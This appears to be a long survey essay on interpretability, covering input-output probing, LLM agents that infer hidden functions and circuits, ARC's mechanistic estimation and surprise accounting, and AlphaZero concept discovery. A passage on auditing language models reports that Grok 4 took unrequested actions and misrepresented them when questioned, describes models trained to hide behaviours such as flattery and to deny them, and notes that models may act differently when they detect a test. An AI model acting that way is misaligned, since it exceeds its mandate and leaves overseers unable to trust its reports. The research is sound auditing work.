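If a function's slope is at most L, a trial at x gives the output to within ε for every input within ε/L of x. With one input between 0 and 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, each trial covers a stretch of 0.02, so 50 trials cover the whole range. Two such inputs take 50² = 2,500 trials, and ten take about 10¹⁷. A bound on slope therefore helps people learn the whole function only when it has very few inputs. With more inputs, it can still help with questions about inputs near one already tried. For example, suppose the price of a flat changes by at most 5,000 per square metre, and a flat of 70 square metres is priced at 252,000. A flat of 72 square metres and the same age must then cost between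 242,000 and 262,000. If the price also never falls as area increases, the larger flat must cost at least 252,000.

### Curves and averages

The simplest way to explore a model is to change one input and see what happens. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) defines a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to an input will change the output. It adds that anyone who can simulate a model can make such predictions. In principle they can, by working through the model once with each input, but participants who worked through a neural network in a study by Slack and colleagues did hardly better than chance at predicting its output after a small change to the input.

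The effect of one change may depend on the other inputs, so analysts often average over many cases. A partial dependence plot sets an input to the value v in all N cases of a dataset, leaves everything else in each case as it was, and plots the average output:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) · Σₖ f(xₖ with input j set to v).

A plot with 20 values of v and 1,000 cases requires 20,000 runs of the model, which take little compute for most models of tabular data. But as *VINE* (2019) points out, averaging hides any differences in shape between the curves for individual cases.

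Averaging over the other inputs can hide an input's effect completely. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is 0. The average is also 0 when x₁ is −1. The curve for x₁ is therefore flat, and so is the curve for x₂. A reader might conclude that neither input matters, although changing the sign of either one always changes the sign of the output.

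*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. For the product, half of the curves for x₁ rise from −1 to 1 and the other half fall from 1 to −1. Colouring the curves by the value of x₂ makes the rule obvious.

This works less well for the product of three such inputs. Some of the individual curves for x₁ still rise and others fall, so the analyst can see that something interacts with x₁. But colouring the curves by x₂ leaves a mixture of rising and falling curves in each colour, and so does colouring them by x₃. The analyst has to think of colouring them by both inputs at once. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs to consider, not counting larger groups.

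These plots can also mislead by running the model on cases that never occur. If an analyst varies the area of every flat but leaves its number of bedrooms unchanged, the average will include flats of 25 square metres with four bedrooms. The function has an output for such a flat, but that output is not part of its behaviour on the input distribution.

### Nearest counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would produce a different output. Take the bank that approves a loan if 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ ≥ 5. An applicant with inputs (1, 0, 0, 1) scores 4, and changing x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the score to 6, so "you would have been approved with x₂" is a correct counterfactual. Changing x₃ instead would also work. But for an applicant with inputs (0, 0, 0, 1), changing x₂ raises the score only to 3, so the bank would still reject the loan.

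In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) also argue more generally that a counterfactual answers a clear question about one case and need not apply to any other. People may still learn something about the function from a series of counterfactuals. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people learned more in an abstract task from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones.

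Finding the nearest counterfactual by trial can also take many attempts. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a person has to try all 20 single changes and all 190 pairs of changes to establish that changing one or two inputs would not reverse a decision.

Bordt and colleagues describe all these tools as statistics of functions. A partial dependence curve reduces a function of many inputs to one line, much as an average income reduces a population's incomes to one number. Both are useful to people who know which questions they answer. One common mistake they list is assuming that an input is irrelevant because its attribution (a score for its contribution to a prediction) is zero. Trusting the flat curves for x₁x₂ is a similar mistake. They think researchers should ask which specific questions a tool can answer, not whether its output is an explanation.

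### Language models as experimenters

Choosing informative inputs takes time and ingenuity, so researchers have tried to automate it. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether language models could do this. It contains more than 2,000 functions with known rules, including formulas, operations on strings of letters, and rules such as "give the country's capital, unless the country is in South America". The language model could run a hidden function on any inputs it chose, and then had to describe the function in words and, for functions on numbers and strings, in code.

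Code for a numerical function passed if its squared error from −128 to 128 was less than a tenth of the function's average square. Another language model tested descriptions in words by choosing which of three examples fitted the description, so guessing would score about 33%.

GPT-4, the best model tested, wrote acceptable code for 33% of the numerical functions and 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions of the string functions scored 82%, which suggests that the description test was much easier to pass than the code test. Overall, GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of functions adequately.

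Some failures came from poorly chosen inputs. One group of functions scored words by their association with a hidden concept. GPT-4 tended to begin with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing if the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*. It scored 56% on these functions on its own and 89% when the researchers gave it ten words to start with, two of them relevant.

GPT-4 also missed small regions where a function behaved differently. In some numerical functions, the researchers had overwritten an interval 5 to 20 units long. About 50 evenly spaced trials would have hit any such interval.

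In other cases, the conclusion was wrong even though the trials were good. One function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then reported that the drop happened between −6 and 0.

### What agents achieved in 2026

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set models much harder problems of this kind. They hid a new variant of each of 118 published scientific formulas in a simulator with realistic noise, and the models chose which measurements to make within a fixed budget. A model earned half marks for recovering the published formula and full marks for recovering all the added terms. GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 58.7%, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 33.5%. So the best models typically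 found the published formula and some of the added terms.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for both a description and code, as FIND did. The agents placed particles in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, watched them move, and had to explain the law and predict new trajectories. The strongest agents passed in about half of the 22 worlds and consistently failed where the law involved something hidden, such as invisible particles. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

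The most demanding test was to reproduce a function exactly. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six hours to rebuild a computer circuit from its responses at the pins. The circuits had memory, so an output could depend on all the inputs so far. Of 648 attempts, 102 (15.7%) passed every hidden test, and 87 of the passing attempts were by GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

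An agent that recognises the type of circuit can rule out most functions before it has finished exploring. In half of the attempts, agents had no description of the circuit's purpose, and in all 51 successes in that half, the agent had identified at least the general class of circuit. In one of these attempts, GPT-6-Astra held the input constant, saw one nonzero result in every 1,024 samples, and combined this with other clues to infer that the circuit computed a Fourier transform. It then needed far fewer experiments than an agent with no idea what the circuit computed. Recognition was often not enough, however. Only 44 of the 183 attempts in which agents identified the exact type succeeded.

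Some incorrect copies closely match the original function, with a single exception. Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a network circuit and carefully tested addresses near the edge of the local network, but never tried 255.255.255.255, which the original circuit treats as a broadcast to every device on the local network. The copy looked for a route to that address instead and failed 25 of 169 tests. Gou and colleagues note that even a copy that passes all their tests may differ from the original on an untested input.

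Better strategies should help. *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) observes that agents can waste measurements on similar inputs, or fit a familiar equation before they have worked out what the output depends on. Its method uses a separate program to choose further inputs. *Schema* (2026) has agents record what they learn as programs they can run and test. Its agent solved all 21 public games in a benchmark where the rules are hidden.

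### Exploring large language models

A large language model has too many possible inputs to explore systematically. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Researchers therefore look for particular kinds of behaviour, increasingly with the help of other language models.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, is a prominent example. A researcher writes a short instruction about what to investigate. An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the user and simulates any tools, while the model under study responds over many turns. A third model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 instructions and two auditor models, which gave 362 conversations per model studied. It reports that Grok 4 tended to take actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresent them when questioned.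 A nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

Such findings show that a model can behave in a certain way, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The conversations are a sample from the researchers' list of situations, and Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary choice of what to include. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the results can also vary with the background material the auditor receives.

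To measure how much auditors miss, researchers need models whose peculiarities they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An investigating agent could make ten guesses about each model. Using ordinary conversation, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It noticed a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. A wider range of inputs helped a lot, as the ten starting words did in FIND. When another model wrote a varied set of unfinished texts for the trained model to continue, and the agent read all the results, its success rate rose to 58%.

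Another difficulty is that a model may respond to signs that an input is a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, point out that audits assume a model behaves in a simulated situation as it would in real use. This assumption can fail because a test and a real request that differ in some detail are different inputs, and f may give different outputs for them. If it does, the auditor's findings are true of f on the test inputs but not on the real requests, and more tests of the same kind won't correct this.

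### Whether knowledge of behaviour is enough

Some researchers would not call any of this interpretability. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez consider a model interpretable only if people at least partly understand the mechanism by which it works. On this view, someone who finds a pattern by trying a thousand inputs has no reason to expect it to hold for other inputs unless they know what produces it.

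Räz would reply that it depends on what people want to understand. If they want to understand f, its behaviour is all there is to understand. Bordt and colleagues extend a similar argument to research on the inside of networks. In their view, its results are also statistics, but researchers look for a statistic that is informative about a particular network instead of applying the same one to every function. People should still ask which concrete questions they can answer with the result.

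The behavioural side seems right about what counts as understanding f, because a fact about the weights that doesn't affect any output isn't a fact about the function. But trying inputs may still be a poor way to gain this understanding. Even the 21 trials for an additive function are enough only if you already know the function is additive.

*AuditBench* offers some evidence that trying inputs works better in practice than studying activations. The most successful tools needed only inputs and outputs. Tools that examined or altered the models' activations helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall. This evidence is not decisive, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had produced. Better investigators might get more out of the same activations.

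The two approaches also work well together. Claude Opus 5.5 was testing a kind of network address that has about 4.3 billion possible values, so random trials would almost certainly have missed 255.255.255.255. An engineer could find the exception by reading the original circuit's source code, or guess it from knowing that network designers reserve this address for broadcasts. One trial would then be enough to check how the circuit treats it.

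## How much an account must explain to count as understanding

Most accounts of trained networks leave something out. Gao and colleagues' account of how a network closes brackets omitted 48 neurons, and the sum of cosines for addition modulo 113 missed 5% of the variance in the scores. People can measure such gaps by running the network and comparing its outputs with those the account predicts. But a close match doesn't show that the account explains why the network performs well. For example, "It finds the position of the second-largest number" may fit 95% of a network's outputs, but someone could write it without looking at the network's weights.

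Some researchers therefore set a stricter standard and require the account to help someone deduce the model's accuracy from its parameters. They judge the account by the length of the resulting proof, the error of the estimate, or the number of bits of coincidence the account leaves unexplained.

### Short proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then proved that each model is right on at least some share b of all inputs. They first proved that a certain calculation on the weights always gives a valid lower bound on accuracy, then used a computer to do that calculation for each model. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of calculation, and the bound is tight if b is close to the true accuracy.

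If the inputs are four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding. Each model has one attention head, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Someone who knows this can calculate, for each possible largest number, the most attention that smaller numbers could draw away from it. Each calculation covers many inputs, so the proof is much shorter. The bound on accuracy is also looser, because the proof assumes the worst case even for inputs where it doesn't happen.

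Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and checked that their proofs carried over to 151 models trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The test is demanding because a proof that relies on a false claim about the weights fails.

Requiring a proof may be too demanding for larger networks. A short description of a weight matrix is nearly always approximate, and the remainder often looks like noise, but we can't assume in a proof that this noise cancels out. Suppose that 64 small errors each shift a score by 0.01, up or down. The proof has to allow for a total shift of 0.64, although errors with independent random signs would typically add up to about 0.08. These allowances compound from one step of the calculation to the next, which Gross and colleagues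 identify as a key obstacle.

### Estimates that match sampling

One way around this obstacle is to treat small errors as independent unless there is a reason not to, which gives an estimate of the accuracy instead of a guaranteed bound. The Alignment Research Center, an organisation that does theoretical research on AI safety, takes this approach. In January 2026 it released a collection of tiny trained models, and its post about them, *AlgZoo*, treats an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of how well the model performs. An estimate is mechanistic if someone deduces it from the model's structure without generalising from sample runs. If a model has to choose between ten options, "10% accurate" is already a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

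The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a function that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tried. Someone who treats these inputs as a sample will estimate that the average output is 1. Suppose a mechanistic estimator has only a rough argument that the average is 0 and no other information about the function's structure. If the function takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, the estimator should answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing in that argument implies that the other million or so outputs resemble the hundred observed. This is a bad estimate if the function always outputs 1. The rule is deliberately strict so that a mechanistic estimate can be good only if the explanation behind it is good.

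The test is whether a mechanistic estimate of a model's average output is, on average, at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If the model's outputs have variance σ², the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of σ²/N. For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, σ² is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. A mechanistic method that uses as much computation as 10,000 runs therefore has to match or beat a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

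The Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do this if it receives suitable advice about the network that is not much longer than the list of parameters. The argument is that any difference from the expected average must come from structure, which the advice can describe, or from chance. Suppose that a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 on about 49% of input combinations, when a rough argument predicts 50%. The reason might be that only the first ten inputs matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The advice should then mention the ten inputs but not the number 502, which has no further explanation and which the estimator can find by checking all 1,024 combinations. A complete account therefore doesn't have to explain everything, since some facts about a function are accidents that one can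 only find by checking.

As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the advice could simply contain the answer. The Center closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator G receives a random context that the advice could not anticipate, and has to estimate the average output over x. If f is the model's function, the requirement is

E_c[ (G(c) − E_x f(c, x))² ] ≤ E_c[ Var_x f(c, x) ] / N,

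where E is an average and Var a variance over the variable shown. Writing down the answer for every context would usually take far too much space.

The principle remains unproved, and it isn't fully formal because the Center has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers also hoped that mechanistic estimates could always do strictly better than sampling. As the number of runs grows, the squared errors of sampling shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum has no limit. The stronger conjecture was that there is always a mechanistic method whose squared errors have a finite sum. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true in several cases, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true, but false in general. The counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found, doesn't refute the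 original principle, which only requires mechanistic estimates to do as well as sampling.

### Counting surprise

An estimate might match sampling and still leave something unexplained. The Center's stricter test, surprise accounting, measures the unexplained part in bits. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin carry ten bits.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. To someone who expected it to guess, this is 1,000 bits of surprise. Now suppose an explanation identifies 30 features of the weights, each of which had a 50% chance of being there, and the right answers all follow from these features. The features carry 30 bits of surprise and the answers add none, so the total is 30. Coincidences in an explanation's premises also count toward the total, so moving them there doesn't lower it.

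The total surprise will rarely reach zero, because training selected the model's parameters for good performance, which makes them unusual. The Center measures the strength of this selection in bits of optimisation. Roughly, if one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the parameters would perform as well, training supplied 40 bits. The Center counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the optimisation that went into selecting it. Any further surprise would mean that the account treats something as a coincidence when there is a reason for it.

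### A network with ten parameters

The models in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The Center has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output a score for each position. The network should give the highest score to the position of the second-largest number. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The smallest network that the Center describes has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. A version that the researchers later wrote by hand shows how it works. Its hidden units u and v start at 0. When it reads a number x, it updates them both at once:

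u ← ReLU(−u + v + x)

v ← ReLU(u − v − x)

At the end, it gives the first position a score of u − v and the second a score of v − u. If it reads 3 and then 1, the units (u, v) are (3, 0) after the first number and (0, 2) after the second. The scores are −2 and 2, so it correctly chooses the second position. For any two numbers, the first position's score equals the second number minus the first, so this version is always right.

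The trained network has weights with the same signs but slightly different sizes, and it makes an error about once in 13,000 lists. Let x₀ and x₁ be the two numbers, and let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The researchers worked through five steps to explain its accuracy.

| Step | Surprise |
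|---|---|
| Rescale the hidden units so that the input weights are +1 and −1 | 0 bits |
| Check the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 weights between hidden units is above 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Deduce that the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, with Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ in each, where a₀ and a₁ are positive | 0 bits |
| Check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four of the wedges | 4 bits |
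| Check that a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two | 22 bits |

Rescaling and deduction count as zero bits because they don't depend on any coincidence in the weights. Each yes-or-no check counts as one bit, and each agreement to 1 part in 2¹¹ counts as 11 bits.

In the four wedges, the checks guarantee that Δ has the right sign. For example, if both numbers are positive and x₁ is larger, then a₁ > a₀ makes Δ negative. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer switches, but the network switches along the slightly different line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts this line by about 1/4,096 of a radian, which creates a sliver of errors on each side of the origin. Together the slivers take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle, or about 1 part in 13,000. This agrees with the measured error rate, so this account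 almost fully explains the network's accuracy.

The total is about 40 bits. The Alignment Research Center considers this a full understanding because training plausibly had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal. That judgement is the weakest part of the argument, since nobody measured how much optimisation took place. The number of bits in the weights gives an upper limit, but at 32 bits per parameter that limit would be 320 bits, which is too high to settle the matter. The estimate passes the sampling test much more clearly, because it took a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

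### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

Checking wedges one at a time soon stops working as the number of steps grows, because the number of regions grows exponentially and the surprise from checking them all would exceed the number of bits in the weights. The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries among its 32 parameters to reduce the number of checks. They roughly matched sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" fully understand this network. They also used the analysis to write a version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

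The network with 16 hidden units reads ten numbers, has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. Here the researchers looked for units with a meaning. After rescaling, units 2 and 4, which we can call p and q, are almost independent of the rest and approximately follow these rules:

p ← ReLU(p + q)

q ← ReLU(x − p − q)

| Number read | p | q | p + q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
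| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

So p + q is the largest number so far (or 0, if all have been negative). Unit p holds the maximum before the latest number, and q holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 is approximately the maximum so far minus the latest number. Units 6 and 1 are similar, but unit 6 leaves the second-to-last number out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. These features are therefore useful for the task. The researchers used all ten in a network they wrote by hand, which has 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time.

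This doesn't yet explain the trained network. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained units to units in the handwritten version. They also left out the approximation errors, which matter more for the more complex units. As a result, they couldn't derive the 95.3% figure from the weights. The handwritten network shows one way to do the task, but it computes a different function from the trained network and makes about a fifth as many errors.

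The Center challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does. To rule out lucky guesses, a method has to match sampling on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. Two people who replied to the post online explained more about the units. One found that four of them closely follow a combination of the largest number so far and the second-largest, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, and that its position on the spiral encodes the position in the list. A researcher from the Center asked whether this could be used to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reply extended the analysis but did not give an estimate.

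*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described these models as uninterpreted at the end of August 2026, and the sampling target as surprisingly difficult. No person or AI system seems to have announced a solution since. This is striking when AI systems are proving famous conjectures, though it may partly reflect how few people have tried.

This network does fairly well by the standard of articulable computation. "It outputs the position of the second-largest number" is a short statement of its function that is wrong on 4.7% of inputs. People who know this can predict most of its answers, but they don't know which lists it gets wrong or why its weights get the others right. Not knowing which lists it gets wrong is a gap in their understanding of the function. Learning why the weights work on the other lists would matter to that understanding mainly because it might show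 them where the network fails.

### A contest on random networks

The Center is starting with random networks and hopes to work up to trained ones. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the much harder inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights.

The basic method follows the statistics of the inputs through the network. If the inputs are normal with mean 0, a weighted sum of them is also normal, with some standard deviation s. After a ReLU unit replaces the sum's negative values with 0, its average is exactly s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The ReLU outputs are not normal, so the method needs corrections from the second layer on. It tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's mean, spread, lopsidedness and so on. For wide networks,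 Hilton and co-workers got more accurate estimates with this method, which doesn't run the network at all, than by sampling.

The method breaks down as networks get deeper. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a competition to improve it, which the Alignment Research Center and the contest platform AIcrowd opened in May 2026. Contestants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random network and estimate the average output of each unit in its last layer. They could use any method, including sampling. The score, where lower is better, is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. Shares below a set minimum count as that minimum.

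Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. For example, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread ones and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Team Puffi scored better still, at 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. Their method, described in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, also used evenly spread inputs, then applied a correction based on a mechanistic estimate for the first nine layers. The correction reduced the error by about 18% on their own test networks. Team Puffi's *Phase 1 Write-Ups* describes a purely mechanistic entry whose score was 18 times worse.

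*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that methods which track only means and spreads level off at a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling, however much computation they use. Small errors in the estimated means neither die out nor grow from layer to layer, so they accumulate over all 32 layers.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to give mechanistic methods a better chance. The results were the reverse of those in Phase 1.

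| Method | Score in Phase 1 | Score in Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A mechanistic entry | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The Phase 2 figures come from *Everything we tried* by 504aldo, a participant who was about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. They are provisional, because AIcrowd awards the prizes after running the programs on new networks, but a gap of about 200 times is too large for new networks to reverse. Mechanistic estimates can therefore beat sampling by a wide margin or lose to it, depending on the network's shape.

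The contest tests methods of estimation more than anyone's understanding of a function. A random network has learned no task for an account to describe. A good estimate may also rest on something nobody understands. For example, 504aldo's entry roughly halved its error by replacing a computationally demanding part of the fourth cumulant with a multiple of the covariance, using one fitted number per layer. Why this works is an open question. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that the judges are less interested in methods that rely heavily on fine-tuned constants or opaque code written by language models, so the Center evidently doesn't regard a low error as sufficient evidence of insight.

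### Average accuracy and individual outputs

Different functions can have the same accuracy. Of two networks that are each right 95.3% of the time, one might fail mainly on lists whose two largest numbers are close together, and the other mainly on lists whose largest number comes last. Someone who knows only their accuracy, even exactly, can't tell these functions apart or say what either will output for a given list.

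The contexts in the matching sampling principle answer part of this objection. If the context c is the first five numbers in the list, the estimator has to estimate the network's accuracy on lists that begin that way. More detailed contexts require more detailed knowledge of the function. But the requirement holds only on average over random contexts, so the estimator may be badly wrong about rare ones. And if c is the whole input, the estimator can satisfy the requirement by running the model once, which takes no understanding.

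A better reply is that people often learn more from the derivation than from the number. The analysis of the ten-parameter network shows that it errs only when its two inputs agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. People who know this can predict its output for nearly any pair of numbers and recognise the pairs they should be unsure about. Sampling would have provided very little of this knowledge of f, since only about one run in 13,000 produces an error. Derivations for larger networks may not be as informative to people. The Alignment Research Center expects its explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps as incomprehensible, and intends them for an algorithm to read.

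For some purposes, the average is what people want to know. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the aim of estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if no one has seen it do so. Suppose that a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total. They would still need good evidence that the conditions are independent. If the three always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

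### Whether a partial account is enough

Many researchers doubt that complete accounts are worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now prefers to start from a concrete problem, try simple methods first, and measure progress on a task that shows whether the method helps. On this view, an account is good enough if it serves its purpose, however much of the network it leaves unexplained.

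There is good evidence that partial accounts can be useful. Gao and colleagues predicted how a network would be fooled by long lists, although they had not explained all of its circuit. Doctors can find and remove a misleading asthma effect in a pneumonia model without studying its other curves. It would be unreasonable to require 40 bits of surprise or fewer before calling either of these understanding. People also understand the function that the network for addition modulo 113 computes, whether or not anyone can derive the network's accuracy from its weights.

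The Alignment Research Center replies that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so fully understanding a language model requires being able to understand how a network does this. This argument is correct, but it matters only to people who want a full understanding. The Center cares more about applications such as estimating rare failures than about understanding for its own sake, and it describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

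The two sides disagree mainly about which questions people will need to answer, and less about what understanding is. A partial account may be enough to predict typical outputs, find a particular mistake or compare two models, and people can test it on the task at hand. It is much weaker support for the claim that a model never does something, because an exception may lie in the part that nobody has explained. For example, one 432-parameter network gets 4.7% of lists wrong. Someone who can't explain those errors can only rely on sampling to show that a particular error happens less than once in a million lists.

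## Which people, and which machines, a function is interpretable to

Whether an account explains enough of a function depends partly on who uses the account. A doctor may find a plot sufficient, while a mathematician may prefer a formula. So anyone who claims that people can understand a function has to say which people.

### A novice, an estate agent and a mathematician

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that interpretability depends on the user. It distinguishes an interpretation, the simple gist a person needs to make a decision, from an explanation, a detailed description of how an output came about. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation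 is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

In another of Broniatowski's examples, a model predicts a very small chance of rain. A beachgoer takes this to mean "essentially no chance" and goes to the beach. A meteorologist looks at the model's coefficients, recognises the signs of a cold front and makes other plans. Broniatowski reports that people's skills and personality traits affect how much detail they want and can use, and concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to different users.

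This is good evidence that people need different things from a model. But the beachgoer understands only what one output means for the afternoon and knows nothing about the function, so the example doesn't show that understanding a function differs from user to user.

Räz holds that it should not be purely subjective. On his view, a definition of grasping a function should make it something that people can teach, acquire and verify in one another. One can test both views on the earlier model of flat prices, with area A in square metres and age B in years, where a bracket marked + counts as zero if it is negative:

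f = 200,000 + 3,000(A − 50)₊ − 2,000(50 − A)₊ − 10(A − 50)₊(B − 30)₊.

A novice who has never seen the plus sign used this way can't use the formula. After five minutes of teaching, they can work out a price but may still have little idea how age affects it. An estate agent might not be able to read the formula either, but could learn a lot from a table of 20 prices, because agents already know patterns like "age only counts against the bigger flats".

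A mathematician can see that for flats over 50 square metres and over 30 years old, each extra square metre adds 3,000 − 10(B − 30) to the price. This amount falls to zero at 330 years and is negative after that. The model therefore prices a 400-year-old flat of 50 square metres at 200,000 and one of 100 square metres at only 165,000. The mathematician may not know whether such flats exist, but the agent will know whether the old town has any.

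So the same line of algebra is interpretable to one of these people and not to the others. But every question about f has the same right answer for all three. The mathematician can teach the novice what happens to very old flats, then check the lesson by asking about a 430-year-old flat, where each extra square metre subtracts 1,000. The two views are therefore compatible, because people who know different things need different accounts, but other people can test whether an account has worked. A claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies an audience and how much teaching that audience may have. The definition by Barbiero and colleagues specifies the audience by including the user's own reasoning, h.

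### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The novice lacked only notation that other people could explain. A model that relies on concepts nobody has is harder to understand. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. This suggests that the deeper layers use something else, although they might encode the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

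*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach people such concepts. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search and plays better than any human.

They represented a concept as a list of weights v on the activations in one layer of the network. To find one, they took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and a worse sequence that its search had considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of each, they looked for the v with the smallest total size such that

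v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

The concept is then something that is more present throughout the preferred plan than in the alternative. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

Most lists found this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it, trained that version on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

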